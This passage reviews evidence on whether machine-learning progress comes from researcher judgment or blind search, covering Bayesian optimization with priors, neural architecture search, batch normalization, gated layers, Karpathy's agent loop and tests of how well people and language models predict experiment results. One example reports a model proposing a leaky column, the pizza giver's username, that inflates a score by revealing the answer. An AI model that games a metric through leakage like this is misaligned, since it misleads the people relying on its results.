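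They wanted to explain why the cost of developing a new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, after inflation, although laboratory tools became vastly faster and cheaper. They hypothesise that a screen that predicts well soon leads to good treatments, and researchers then move on to diseases for which they have only worse screens. This would be a complexity brake, because each success leaves problems on which good candidates are harder to recognise. The model shows that a modest loss of accuracy could cancel out enormous gains in speed, but it doesn't show that this happened.

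### Rare large gains

Very large gains are extremely rare under a normal curve, but in research a few ideas may account for most of the progress. The ranking formula can then be badly wrong. Suppose 999 of 1,000 ideas have ordinary gains with a standard deviation of 1, and one exceptional idea gains 100. A predictor that ranks the ordinary ideas perfectly but rates the exceptional one as average has a correlation of about 0.3 over the whole list. The formula predicts that the top-ranked idea will deliver 30% of the best gain, but it delivers about 3%. A small test can also greatly overestimate the correlation. A random sample of 100 of these ideas would miss the exceptional one nine times out of ten, and the predictor would then appear to be perfect.

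Judgment can also be more valuable than the formula suggests when large gains are rare. A predictor that picks out the exceptional idea half the time has a 50% chance of finding it in one run, while random search would need 500 runs for the same chance. When progress comes from a few big ideas, recognising them matters much more than judging ordinary ideas accurately.

Bansal and colleagues' data include one such case, from a task of predicting which online requests for free pizza succeed. Claude Fable 5.1 suggested adding a column with the giver's username, if known. Only successful requests have a giver, so the column reveals much of the answer, and the score rose by 2.75 standard deviations. Opus 5.5 predicted a rise of 2.96, while the open-weight model Kimi K3 predicted a fall.

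### Advisers who make the same mistakes

A laboratory might try to improve its judgment by averaging estimates from several people or models, which works well if their errors are independent. Suppose each adviser's estimate is the truth plus some noise and has a correlation of 0.7 with the truth. The average of four estimates then has a correlation of 0.89 with the truth. But if the advisers' errors have a correlation of 0.8 with one another, perhaps because they learned from the same papers, the average of four reaches only 0.73, and adding more advisers cannot raise it above 0.74.

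Requiring an idea to get past every adviser in turn also loses good ideas, because each adviser rejects some. In one of Scannell and Bosley's examples, a tenth of the candidates are good and each filter passes the top tenth. A single filter with a correlation of 0.9 with the outcome has to screen 14 candidates for each good one it finds. Three filters in a row, each with a correlation of 0.6 with the outcome and with the others, have to screen 70. Adding a filter that mostly repeats the earlier one and predicts the outcome poorly can even lower the proportion of good candidates among those that pass.

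If a thousand ideas are variations on twenty, the researcher has closer to twenty candidates, and m(N) is smaller than it would be for a thousand unrelated ideas. If the researcher overrates one of the twenty, its variations may fill the top of the list, so running the first five instead of only the first gives little protection against that mistake.

### Putting a belief into the search

Researchers can act on a belief about which designs are best by making those designs more likely to be tried, without ruling out the others. The search can then correct a mistaken belief, which it can't do if the other designs are discarded. Bayesian optimization, a standard method for choosing hyperparameters automatically, can be adapted to favor some designs in this way. It fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses the model to choose which setting to run next. The ordinary version doesn't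 let researchers include their opinion about where the best setting lies. *πBO* (Hvarfner, Stoll and colleagues, 2022) gives this as one reason practitioners seldom use the method. It cites a survey of papers from two leading conferences, in which Bayesian optimization accounted for less than 7% of tuning efforts and manual search was the most common method.

Their method, πBO, adds the researcher's opinion as a prior, a probability distribution written down before the search begins. It works as follows.

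1. The researcher gives every setting x a probability π(x) of being the best one. For example, many users of the Adam training algorithm would put most of the probability near a learning rate of 0.001. No setting may have a probability of zero.
2. The program runs a few settings drawn from this distribution, starting with the most probable.
3. It fits a model to the results, which gives a predicted loss for each untried setting and a measure of how uncertain the prediction is.
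4. From the model it calculates each setting's expected improvement, the average amount by which the setting would beat the lowest loss so far, counting a failure to beat it as zero.
5. It multiplies the expected improvement by π(x)^(β/n), where n is the number of the current run and β expresses the researcher's confidence. It runs the setting with the highest product and goes back to step 3.

The exponent β/n reduces the prior's influence as results come in. Hvarfner and colleagues set β to a tenth of the planned number of runs, so a search of 50 runs has β = 5. Suppose the researcher considers one setting 100 times as likely to be the best as another. The prior favours it by a factor of 100 at the fifth run, 10 at the tenth and only 1.6 at the fiftieth. They also proved that, even with a bad prior, the worst-case gap to the best possible result is at most (max π / min π)^(β/n) times the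 gap in ordinary Bayesian optimization. If the most and least probable settings differ by a factor of 100, this limit is also 1.6 at the fiftieth run, and it approaches 1 as the search continues.

Hvarfner and colleagues tested πBO on two image tasks with 50 runs each. In one, which involved tracing nerve cells in microscope images, it reached the same accuracy as ordinary Bayesian optimization 2.5 times as fast. In the other, a small image-classification task, πBO was better after four runs than the ordinary method after fifty, a 12.5-fold speedup. The priors were centred on the default settings published with the code, which its developers had found by earlier tuning, so part of the saving came from experiments that other people had already run. A researcher's experience would save experiments in the same way, but the speedup doesn't account for the earlier work needed to gain that knowledge.

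When given a narrow prior on the worst part of the search space, πBO recovered on three test problems and ended up with about the same result as a standard Bayesian optimization program.

### Priors on a small budget

Fifty full training runs are too many for a large network. *PriorBand* (Mallik, Hvarfner and colleagues, 2023) combines priors with proxy experiments, which are small runs used to predict the result of a large one. It builds on HyperBand, a method that trains many settings briefly, keeps the best third, trains those three times as long, and repeats until one is left. Because short runs can mislead, HyperBand also starts some rounds with longer runs and fewer settings.

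HyperBand picks its settings at random, while PriorBand draws half of them from the researcher's prior when a round starts with the shortest runs. In rounds that start with longer runs, the prior's share rises to three quarters, then nine tenths, so the program explores more when trials take less computing. Once it has fully trained at least one setting and used up a first round's budget, it also tries small changes to the best setting so far. It then checks whether the most successful settings lie closer to the researcher's guess or to the current best, and draws more often from whichever is closer, so a bad guess loses influence as evidence against it accumulates.

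Mallik and colleagues compared the methods on 12 tuning problems, with a budget equal to about 12 full training runs. With a good prior, PriorBand was at least as good as HyperBand throughout the search on every problem. The bad prior was the worst of 50,000 random settings, and PriorBand still caught up with HyperBand by the end. Simpler ways of using the prior did less well in a preliminary test. Drawing every setting from the prior was best when the prior was good and worst when it was misleading, while always drawing half the settings from it was safe but never the best.

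Fehring, Wever and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Priors in Bayesian Optimization for Hyperparameter Optimization*, found that misleading priors slowed πBO, and that whether it recovered within 500 trials depended on the statistical model it used. Their method, DynaBO, lets the researcher add new priors during the search. It compares the region each new prior favours with the region around the best setting so far, and rejects the prior if the results to date make its region look much less promising. This check prevented most of the damage from misleading priors, though on one language-model task DynaBO often failed to reject them. It also rejected some good priors, which at first left DynaBO behind πBO on two tasks.

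A prior lets a researcher use tacit knowledge by stating where good settings probably lie, without explaining why. It works only for choices already in the search space, so it cannot express a hunch that the network needs a new kind of component. As Fehring and colleagues acknowledge, researchers in this area have tested their methods on artificially generated priors. These tests show how much a good guess would save, but not how often real experts make one.

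## Human choices already built into trial and error

Whoever decides which designs a search may try has already guessed where the good ones are. Someone also has to decide which settings to leave at their defaults, which score to optimise, how small a proxy experiment can be, what to compare the results with, when to stop a run, and which surprising results to investigate. A program can make some of these decisions, but in most searches people make them.

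Bergstra and Cox (2013), in *Hyperparameter Optimization and Boosting for Classifying Facial Expressions*, write that designers of machine-learning systems have two tools, search and intuition, and that intuition means repeating what worked in settings that seem similar. They built their expertise in image recognition into a search space of 238 hyperparameters before seeing the competition data they would test it on. In each round, a program tried 1,000 designs from this space. Their accuracy ranged from 20%, about chance, to 62%. The best single design would have ranked 12th among 56 entries, and a combination of four would have ranked 5th. The winning entry scored 71%. The space left out backpropagation, the standard way to train a network's inner layers, so the search could not have shown whether backpropagation would close the gap.

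### Random designs in a space that people made

In neural architecture search, a program chooses a network's architecture. The first methods needed thousands of GPU-days, and later ones cut this to a few. In most of them, the program designs only a small block, called a cell, and then stacks copies of it according to a plan that people wrote.

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, checked whether the leading methods beat random choice. In one of their two tests, predicting text, the cell has eight nodes. Each node takes its input from one earlier point in the cell and applies one of four functions. The first node has one possible input, the second has two, and so on, so there are 8! × 4⁸, or about 2.6 billion, possible cells. Their program drew more than 300 at random and stopped training the poor ones early, much as HyperBand does.

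They also tried random search with one set of weights shared by every design. Each training step picks a random cell and adjusts only the weights it uses. The program can then score 2,000 random cells without training each one. The table compares both kinds of random search with DARTS, a leading method that uses gradients to choose the cell. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text.

| Method | Perplexity on text | Error on CIFAR-10 images |
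|---|---|---|
| Random designs, as DARTS's inventors tested them | 59.4 | 3.29% |
| Random search that stops poor runs early | 56.4 | 3.03% |
| Random search with shared weights | 55.5 | 2.85% |
| DARTS, as Li and Talwalkar reran it | 55.9 | 2.78% |

A second run of random search with shared weights scored 56.5 on text, where lower is better, so the first run's lead over DARTS may have been luck. A hand-designed network scored 54.4, though it had an extra component that might have helped the others too.

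The success of random search depends on the share of good designs in the space, not on the size of the space. It can therefore do well among 2.6 billion cells without any skill if the people who made the space filled it with good designs.

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci found direct evidence that human choices were already built into neural architecture search in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (2019). They compared search with random sampling, which draws a single design and returns it untested. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) distinguishes this from random search. For each combination of eight search methods and five image datasets, they trained eight designs found by the method and eight random designs from the same space. The random designs were better on average in 13 of the 40 comparisons, and the searched designs were more than 1%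 better in only seven.

Researchers trained 214 designs picked at random from the DARTS space, a set of possible network designs. All of them classified between 96.18% and 97.56% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. When the researchers replaced the space's menu of operations with one they expected to be worse, accuracy fell by only 0.18 percentage points. They concluded that the overall structure, which people had designed, mattered more than the operations the program chose. Since the designs were picked at random, the knowledge behind these scores must be in the space and in the way people train the designs.

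### Defaults, baselines and stopping times

Training methods made more difference than search. Yang and colleagues trained eight random designs in ten ways, from a plain recipe to one with many tricks, such as blanking out part of each image or training for longer. The most elaborate recipe beat the plain one by more than three percentage points, whereas the best search method had gained only 0.69 points over random sampling on the same images. With the most elaborate recipe, one of the eight random designs reached 98.15%, a quarter of a point below the record at the time. Search programs used recipes that other people had spent years tuning, so the published scores credited to search partly reflected that tuning.

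Weak baselines also made search look better than it was. Li and Talwalkar report that ENAS, another leading method, had been compared with a single random design, and DARTS with 8 on text and 24 on images. By stopping poor runs early, they tested over 300 random designs on text and over 700 on images with about as much compute as DARTS used. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) says that the field was slow to learn this lesson, and that simple random search remained the state of the art.

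Stopping training early to compare designs can lead a researcher to keep the worst one. Li and Talwalkar ran DARTS four times and ranked the resulting designs after 100 and after 600 passes through the training images. The design ranked first after 100 passes was last after 600, and the one ranked third had moved up to first.

Small networks are another common proxy. Yang and colleagues trained 32 designs with two different numbers of cells and found a rank correlation of 0.54 between the results. They took this as evidence that shallow networks are a poor guide to deep ones. But when they changed only the random seed, the correlation was 0.48, which means about a quarter of all pairs swapped places. Depth may therefore have little to do with the low correlation, because the designs were so similar in quality that chance alone could reorder them.

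### What the random designs leave unproved

Random choice may do much worse in a wider space. *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* (Bender, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared efficient search with random search on progressively larger and harder spaces, and found that efficient search gave substantial gains on some large, realistic tasks. Bergstra and Cox's space also left a search plenty of room for improvement, since some designs in it did no better than chance. Yang and colleagues point out that a narrow space guarantees decent results quickly but confines the program to what experts already know, which rules out truly new designs.

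Even in the narrow DARTS space, search could improve on the average design. The best of the 214 designs made about 18% fewer errors than average, although part of that difference was luck.

The results also don't show where the knowledge in the search space came from. People may have put it there through good judgment, or they may have collected components that worked in earlier trials. Bergstra and Cox describe the papers at machine-learning conferences as a trial-and-error search carried out worldwide over many years. If they are right, a well-made space could come from trial and error rather than foresight. The same doubt applies to programs that search for new optimizers or whole learning algorithms, since people choose their building blocks too.

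To test whether people design search spaces with insight, one could run the same search on spaces designed by experts and on spaces that a program assembles at random from published components. Yang and colleagues' space of poor operations comes closest to this test, but it kept the experts' overall structure. Their results show that people's choices matter a great deal, but not that people made them with insight.

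### Batch normalization and its mistaken explanation

Ioffe and Szegedy introduced batch normalization in 2015. Networks learn from small batches of examples, and for each batch the method shifts and rescales a layer's values so that they have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. It then applies a second shift and scale, which the network learns. Networks with batch normalization train faster and can use larger learning rates, and within three years most deep-learning models used it.

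Ioffe and Szegedy thought batch normalization worked by holding the inputs to later layers steady. While a network trains, its early layers keep changing, so the inputs to later layers change too. They called this internal covariate shift and argued that it slows learning because later layers have to keep adjusting.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, plotted these inputs during training and were surprised that the inputs were hardly steadier with batch normalization than without it. They then added random noise after each normalization, with a mean and variance that changed at every step. This made the inputs less steady than in a network without batch normalization, but the noisy network still trained almost as well as the one with batch normalization and no added noise, and much better than the network without batch normalization.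 When they added the same noise to that last network, it could not train at all.

In case they had measured the wrong kind of shift, they also compared each layer's gradient before and after the earlier layers had changed, which shows how much the layer has to adjust. Batch normalization often made this difference larger.

Santurkar and colleagues argue instead that batch normalization works by making the loss smoother. The gradient then changes less over each step, so training can safely take larger steps. Other ways of normalizing worked about as well, even though they made the inputs shift more. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) attributes the benefit to separating the weights' length from their direction, but also rejects reduced covariate shift as the explanation.

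This history is a poor example of blind trial, because Ioffe and Szegedy built their component to solve a particular problem. Their theory was wrong, but it led them to a part of the search space where several related methods work, so it did not have to be right in detail. They had also noticed that the method keeps gradients from exploding or vanishing and makes the choice of settings matter less. Perhaps they had a better feel for what goes wrong in training than their theory expressed. They may also have been lucky, which is hard to rule out because nobody has counted the equally plausible theories that produced no useful method.

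The later experiment is better evidence of judgment. Batch normalization already gave good scores, so there would have been no reason to add noise to it in a loop that only selected for better scores. Santurkar and colleagues had to find it odd that the inputs were no steadier, and then think of a way to test whether this mattered.

### Gated layers and divine benevolence

Noam Shazeer, a Google researcher and one of the inventors of the Transformer, the network design behind most language models, offered no theory at all for his own improvement to it. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, changed the feed-forward layer, which processes each position in the text separately. The usual version computes

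max(0, xW₁)W₂

where x is the layer's input and W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights. The new versions compute

(f(xW) ⊗ xV)W₂

where ⊗ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry. The factor f(xW) works as a gate, because it scales each entry of xV up or down. Shazeer tried five choices of f and compared them with three ungated layers. All five gated versions predicted text better. The best reduced the loss from 1.677 to 1.633, which lowers perplexity by about 4%.

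The paper gives no reason for this success and attributes it, "as all else, to divine benevolence". According to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026), the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen families of language models later adopted one of these versions, SwiGLU.

People could take the joke as an admission of blind trial, but the experiment involved many choices that a blind search would not have made:

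- Shazeer took the gate from earlier work on language models and varied only the function inside it.
- A gated layer has three tables of weights instead of two, so he made each a third smaller. Otherwise the new layers might have won simply by being larger.
- He left out dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off parts of the network, because he found that pre-training went better without it.
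- He judged the designs mainly by how well they predicted unseen text, which he believed to be a good indicator of a model's quality.
- He trained each design four times for an eighth of the full length, to see how much the results varied by chance.

The short runs were a good proxy for only some comparisons. The five gated layers finished in the same order in the short and full runs. But after the short runs, GELU, one of the ungated layers, was almost level with the weakest gated layer and clearly ahead of the usual layer. By the end of the full runs, it had fallen slightly behind the usual layer.

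These choices could come from explicit rules as well as from intuition. Giving two designs the same number of weights is ordinary good practice, and Shazeer wrote down how he did it. The decision to try gates in this layer looks most like unspoken judgment. It fits Bergstra and Cox's definition of intuition, since a gate had worked in a setting that seemed similar. Still, a program that moved known components into new places could have produced the same design. The paper reports only eight designs, and without knowing what else Shazeer had tried, nobody can tell how good his guesses usually were.

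Six years later, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offered an explanation based on simplified two-layer networks. It uses the neural tangent kernel, a table of how strongly a training step on one example affects the output for another. When the table's condition number κ (its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest) is large, the network learns some patterns much more slowly than others. After t steps, the loss is at most (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ times its starting value. Guaranteeing a 99% reduction takes about 460 steps if κ is 100, but about 44 if κ is 10.

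Lyu and colleagues show that, for n random training inputs of d numbers each, gating reduces κ from the order of n/d to the order of n/d². In experiments on larger networks, they found that gates mainly speed up training and do little to narrow the gap between results on training data and on unseen data. Shazeer found the improvement without this theory, and laboratories were using it before the theory appeared.

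### Why practitioners tune by hand

*Practitioner Motives to Select Hyperparameter Optimization Methods* (Hasebrook, Morsbach and colleagues, 2022) examines why machine-learning practitioners often tune by hand when automatic methods such as Bayesian optimization usually need fewer trials than simple search. The researchers interviewed 20 practitioners, who had about five years' experience on average, and surveyed 71. Manual tuning was the method most survey participants had used.

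Some of the reasons scientists gave for tuning by hand support the idea that researchers' intuition contains hidden understanding. Three said they tuned by hand when computing was scarce, because they could predict what particular values would do. Others wanted to learn how the model behaves, so they formed a hypothesis, changed a setting and checked the result at once. One complained that relationships between hyperparameters "are often deducible" but that automatic tools usually cannot use them.

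Researchers also tune by hand for reasons unrelated to insight. Some did not want to install new software or learn a method they did not understand. One did it to avoid arguing with colleagues over shared computers. So the popularity of manual tuning is weak evidence that it works.

The survey gives some reason to doubt that manual tuning saves computing. Participants who had tuned by hand to save computing generally felt that they had not succeeded, while those who had used Bayesian optimization were more satisfied. Participants felt that manual tuning did better at helping them understand their models. Hasebrook and colleagues know of no hard evidence that manual tuning beats advanced automatic methods, and they cite several cases where the automatic methods won.

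They add that a fair comparison is difficult because manual tuning relies partly on implicit knowledge that often "cannot be fully extracted from observations of practitioner actions". A log records which values someone tried but not why. The claim about implicit knowledge is their interpretation, not a measured result, since they did not watch people tune and try to reconstruct what those people knew. Asking practitioners about particular incidents might recover more, as it did with the neonatal nurses. Testing how good that knowledge is would take an experiment on tuning skill, since interviews alone can't show it.

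People who use automatic methods to tune hyperparameters also rely on judgment. The people Hasebrook and colleagues interviewed chose which hyperparameters to tune and over what ranges, whichever method they used.

### What Karpathy fixed and what the agent could change

Language-model agents can now take over many of these choices. *Remember, Don't Re-read* (2026) contrasts these agents with older automatic methods, which choose from a fixed set of options. An agent that can rewrite the training code can change the search space. But even in Karpathy's loop, a person had made many decisions before the agent started. The table draws on Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026) and two guides to its code, *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained* and *Karpathy's Autoresearch*.

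| Choice | What Karpathy fixed | What the agent was free to change |
|---|---|---|
| Search space | One file of training code, for one GPU | Anything in the file, including the architecture and the optimizer |
| Defaults | The data, the way of splitting text into tokens, and a context of 2,048 tokens | The starting values of settings in the file, such as batch size |
| Metric | Bits per byte of unseen text | Nothing |
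| Proxy experiment | Five minutes of training | The size of the model it trains in that time |
| Baseline | A first run with the original code, which was already well tuned | Later baselines, since each improvement becomes the new version to beat |
| Stopping | A time limit, and code that aborts obviously broken runs | Nothing about the time limit |
| What to pursue | Written instructions, including a preference for simpler code | Which idea to try next, and which results to follow up |

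Karpathy says he chose bits per byte because it allows a fair comparison between models that split text into tokens differently. The five-minute time limit makes experiments comparable even when the agent changes the size of the model, but it also favours designs that learn quickly on that particular processor over those that start slowly and end up better.

The proxy seems to have worked at a modest scale. Kahn (2026) reports in *'The Karpathy Loop'* that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. When Karpathy applied all 20 to a larger but still fairly small model, it trained 11% faster.

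Critics told Karpathy that he had only rediscovered automated machine learning. He replied that the older architecture search was useless by comparison, because his agent writes arbitrary code, learns from earlier experiments and has access to the internet. These differences are real, but they also mean that the agent draws on human knowledge, through the research papers it can read and the human writing its language model learned from. Its success is therefore not evidence that blind trial and error works.

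*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) compared agents that could edit the training code with agents that could only adjust 14 settings. When limited to the settings, a model with 27 billion parameters did no better than one with 0.8 billion (0.9908 and 0.9904 bits per byte, where lower is better). When they could edit the code, the larger model did better (0.9814 and 0.9910). The narrow search space had hidden the difference between the models, much as the DARTS space hid differences between search methods. Even so, none of the models tested, all from early 2026, beat the best classical method by editing code.

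Freedom to edit the code also makes it easier to fail. One small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, failed to write valid code in 87% to 94% of its attempts, although it did about as well as the 0.8-billion-parameter model when it only had to adjust the settings. A program that changed the code at random would fail even more often. Random choice works in the DARTS space because people made sure every design in it would run and almost all would do well. A searcher choosing from all possible programs needs considerable knowledge just to produce an experiment that runs.

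## How well researchers and language models predict untried experiments

If experience gives researchers a useful feel for training, they should get better results than beginners from the same network. Anand, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Black Magic in Deep Learning* (2020) with 31 people, eight of whom had never trained a network.

### Thirty-one people tune the same network

Each participant had up to two hours to make an image-recognition network as accurate as possible. Everyone had the same network, pictures, type of processor and random seed, so only their choices differed. The researchers did not name the network or dataset, in case someone remembered settings that suited them.

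Participants could change 15 hyperparameters. They had to choose four: the number of passes through the data, the batch size, the loss function and the optimizer (the learning rule). The other 11, including the learning rate, had common default values. Participants watched the loss during each run and could cancel runs that looked poor. Each participant then submitted one set of values, and the researchers trained the network with it ten times and measured its accuracy on unseen pictures.

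More experienced people generally did better. The rank correlation between months of experience and final accuracy was 0.60, where 1 means the two rankings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. The 11 experts (people with more than nine months' experience) also reached 25% and 50% accuracy in fewer tries than the others.

Most experienced participants left the optional settings at their defaults in the first run and made changes from there, while novices tended to change them straight away. Everyone who started from the defaults ended above 50%. Participants could pick a reason for each value from a short list, and those with less experience more often picked "It is just a guess."

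Part of the experts' advantage may therefore come from the simple rule of starting from the defaults. Another part may come from general programming skill rather than knowledge of deep learning. The groups probably differed in programming skill because the novices came from various fields and answered posters and emails, while the experienced participants came through a deep-learning course. Anand and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and also that they tested only one network on one task.

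The study doesn't show that people beat random search either. The researchers tried 320 random settings, which averaged 42% accuracy, while the participants' final choices averaged 56%. But each participant tried about 15 settings and submitted the one they liked best. Accuracy varied so widely across the random settings (a standard deviation of 24 percentage points) that the best of 15 would probably have beaten 56% too. The experts may have done better than the best of 15 random settings, but nobody compared the two.

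### A test with no trial runs

People who tune a network learn from each result, so their final score reflects more than their ability to predict. *ArchitectureIQ* tests prediction alone. Each of its 500 questions describes a dataset and three training recipes, with the code, and asks which recipe will do best on unseen data. The datasets are artificial, such as points on two interleaved spirals, so nobody can have read about results on them. The networks are small and train for between 256 and 2,048 steps.

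The researchers trained each recipe ten times with different random seeds to find the right answers. They kept a question only if the best recipe's worst run beat every run of the other two. This rule makes the answers reliable but removes the close comparisons that researchers often face in practice.

Ten machine-learning researchers each answered 50 of the questions and averaged 51%, when guessing would give 33%. An average that high over 500 answers would almost never happen by luck. This is the most direct evidence that researchers' intuition about training is real, at least on small problems with a clear winner. The table compares the best of the researchers with several language models, which answered all 500 questions.

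| Test-taker | All questions | Only the architecture differs | Only the optimizer differs | Both can differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76% | 58% | 87% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 76% | 61% | 86% | 81% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 72% | 48% | 87% | 83% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 38% | 84% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 52% | 70% | 58% |
| Best researcher | 66% | 64% | 75% | 58% |
| Guessing | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |

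The best researcher's 66% score is partly luck. If all ten researchers had the same 51% chance of getting each question right, the highest score would still average about 62%.

The models did much better on optimizers than on architectures. In such short runs, an optimizer often loses for a simple reason, such as a learning rate too small to move the weights far from their initial values. The effect of an extra layer is harder to predict because it depends on the network's width, the normalization and the task. General ability doesn't seem to help much, since GPT-4o, a 2024 model, beat GPT-6 Astra by 14 points on architectures.

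*ArchitectureIQ* describes the models as sometimes worse than humans on architecture, because GPT-6 Astra scored 38% and the best researcher scored about 65%. But that researcher answered only 22 architecture questions and got 14 right, so the researcher's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere between 43% and 80%. The two leading models' scores are well inside that range. The result shows that architecture is hard for models, but it doesn't show that people are better at it.

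### When the dataset changes the winner

The best recipe can depend on the data. For example, a different recipe won when the two spirals had one turn instead of three. The researchers collected 52 pairs of questions that compared the same recipes on different datasets and had different winners. Anyone who ignores the dataset will pick the same recipe both times, so they cannot score above 50% on these pairs.

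The four models tested on these pairs scored between 46% and 50%, and changed their answer in only 6% to 23% of the pairs. When the same recipe won on both datasets, the models were right 81% to 95% of the time. On another 25 pairs, in which a different recipe won on each dataset, Claude Opus 5 never changed its answer. GPT-6 Astra did best, but got both questions right in only three pairs, about as often as random guessing would.

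These pairs are unusually hard for anyone with fixed preferences, because if the usual favourite wins on one dataset, it loses on the other. The researchers also had trouble finding enough of them, partly because they required a clear winner on both datasets. Ignoring the data may therefore reduce accuracy only slightly on ordinary questions, but it would reduce it more in a new field, where the usual favourites may be wrong. *ArchitectureIQ* suggests that human researchers understand data poorly too, but reports no human scores on these pairs.

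Language models can make some use of facts about a dataset when those facts are written out. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick the better of two programs for a data-science task. Accuracy was 56.7% when the models saw only the task description and the code, and 61.3% when they also saw a written report on the data. Such a report might include, for example, the fact that only 8.5% of the examples belonged to one class. Neither a report on unrelated data nor a sample of the raw data gave any real improvement. The models in *ArchitectureIQ* saw the exact formula or code behind each dataset, but had to work out for themselves what it meant for training.

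### Separating knowledge from lucky guesses

A score of 76% on three-way questions includes some lucky guesses. To remove them, *ArchitectureIQ* assumes that the test-taker knows the answer to a fraction a of the questions and guesses on the rest. With k choices, the expected accuracy is

acc(k) = a + (1 − a)/k

Solving for a gives

a = (k × acc − 1)/(k − 1)

The leading models' 76% corresponds to a = 0.64, and the researchers' average of 51% to a = 0.27. Under this simplification, the average researcher knew the answer to about a quarter of the questions.

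The researchers also gave four models questions with two, three, five and ten choices, and the formula fitted each model's scores well. But it can't hold for every number of choices, because it implies that a model with a = 0.64 would pick the best of a million designs 64% of the time.

The formula already fails on much shorter lists in the data from Zheng and colleagues. Their best model found the top program 61.3% of the time with two candidates, 43.4% with three, 35.0% with four and 31.1% with five. The two-candidate result gives a = 0.23, which predicts 38% for five candidates. Some of their candidates were probably closer in performance than *ArchitectureIQ* allowed. For long lists of real ideas, the ranking formula based on the correlation r is a better guide, because it gives credit for choosing an idea that is nearly the best.

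### Twenty written rules

In mathematics, people can often work out an answer they didn't see at first. If knowledge about training were organised similarly, longer reasoning should improve the models' predictions. The researchers gave several models the same 50 questions with reasoning set at levels from none to the maximum. Accuracy changed by little more than chance could explain. The models rarely changed their answers, and longer reasoning mostly added detail to support them.

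Giving the models ten worked examples didn't reliably help. Claude Opus 5 scored 70% with and without them, one other model improved slightly, and two got slightly worse. The human researchers didn't clearly improve as they went through their questions. *ArchitectureIQ* concludes that this intuition is still closer to alchemy than to a scientific language, the same comparison Rahimi made in 2017.

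The next experiment gives a different impression. The researchers used Claude Opus 5 to build up a list of written rules over eight rounds:

1. Opus answered 50 new questions and listed the rules behind each answer, with a share of the credit for each rule. It could use existing rules or write new ones.
2. A program compared the answers with the results. A rule's share counted as a success if the answer was right and as a failure if it was wrong.
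3. Another language model merged duplicates and could replace rules that were too broad with narrower ones.
4. The program chose up to 20 rules for the next round, favouring those with a good record but giving a bonus to those with little testing.

Adding the final list to GPT-4o's prompt raised its accuracy on 50 separate questions from 53.2% to 67.6%, close to Opus's level. GPT-4o's weights had not changed, so the improvement came entirely from the list.

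One of the rules compares the optimizers Adam and Adagrad. Adam changes a weight by roughly its learning rate η at each step, so the weight can move about ηT in T steps. Adagrad takes smaller and smaller steps, which add up to about 2η√T. Adam therefore overtakes Adagrad after about

(2η_Adagrad / η_Adam)²

steps. If Adagrad's learning rate is ten times Adam's, it stays ahead for about 400 steps. Networks in these questions have usually not finished learning when the run ends, so the optimizer that moves the weights further tends to win. This rule was right about 74% of the time, weighted by the credit Opus gave it. Two published rules about architecture managed only 63% and 65%.

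### How much of this knowledge is tacit

GPT-4o's improvement suggests that much of the knowledge needed for this test is tacit only in Collins's relational sense, meaning someone could write it down with effort. The results of simple formulas also suggest this. A logistic regression, which adds up weighted features of each question, scored 74.2% after training on questions of the same kind. A hand-built set of rules based on how far each optimizer moves the weights scored 78.2%, higher than any language model, although its makers developed it on the same 500 questions. Similarly, weighted sums of test scores outperformed the clinicians whose judgments they imitated.

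The rules may not describe how Opus actually chooses, but they still passed useful knowledge to GPT-4o. They did not reliably improve Opus's own performance, so they mostly put into words what it could already do. Nobody tried to extract the human researchers' knowledge or tested whether reading the rules improved their scores. Twenty rules may help as much as they do only because the questions cover small networks and short runs. A large laboratory might need thousands, with many exceptions.

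Liu, who helped create the test, expects that people will eventually be able to put all such knowledge into words. Liu argues in *AI4AI needs its own "world model"* that leading researchers can already imagine how a training curve will change if they double the learning rate, but that the field has had too little time to develop a language for this. Physics needed centuries to develop its own.

Longer reasoning didn't help, but that is weak evidence that the knowledge has no structure. The rule about Adam and Adagrad is a small piece of theory, and anyone who knows it can reason from it to cases they have never seen. GPT-4o may have lacked such principles or failed to apply them. Someone who doesn't know the right principle won't necessarily find it by thinking longer, even in a subject with a well-developed theory.

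### Predicting how much an idea will help

A researcher deciding whether an experiment is worth running also needs to know how large its effect is likely to be. Bansal and colleagues, at the company Autolab, asked five models to predict exact scores on eight past data-science competitions. They collected 288 ideas, half meant to improve the score and half meant to make it worse while still looking plausible, and analysed 269 of them. They gave the models the existing program, its score, the idea and the changes to the code.

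| Model | R² | Predicted the right direction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% |

R² is the square of the correlation r between predicted and actual changes. Someone who always predicted a worse score would have been right about the direction roughly 57% of the time. Many of the mistakes about direction involved tiny changes, whose sign could depend on how the data happened to be split.

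The models also misjudged their own proposals. When asked to propose improvements, Fable 5.1 succeeded 88% of the time, GPT-6 Astra 62% and Kimi K3 52%. The models were no more optimistic about their own ideas than about other models', so the misjudgments don't seem to come from a bias toward their own ideas.

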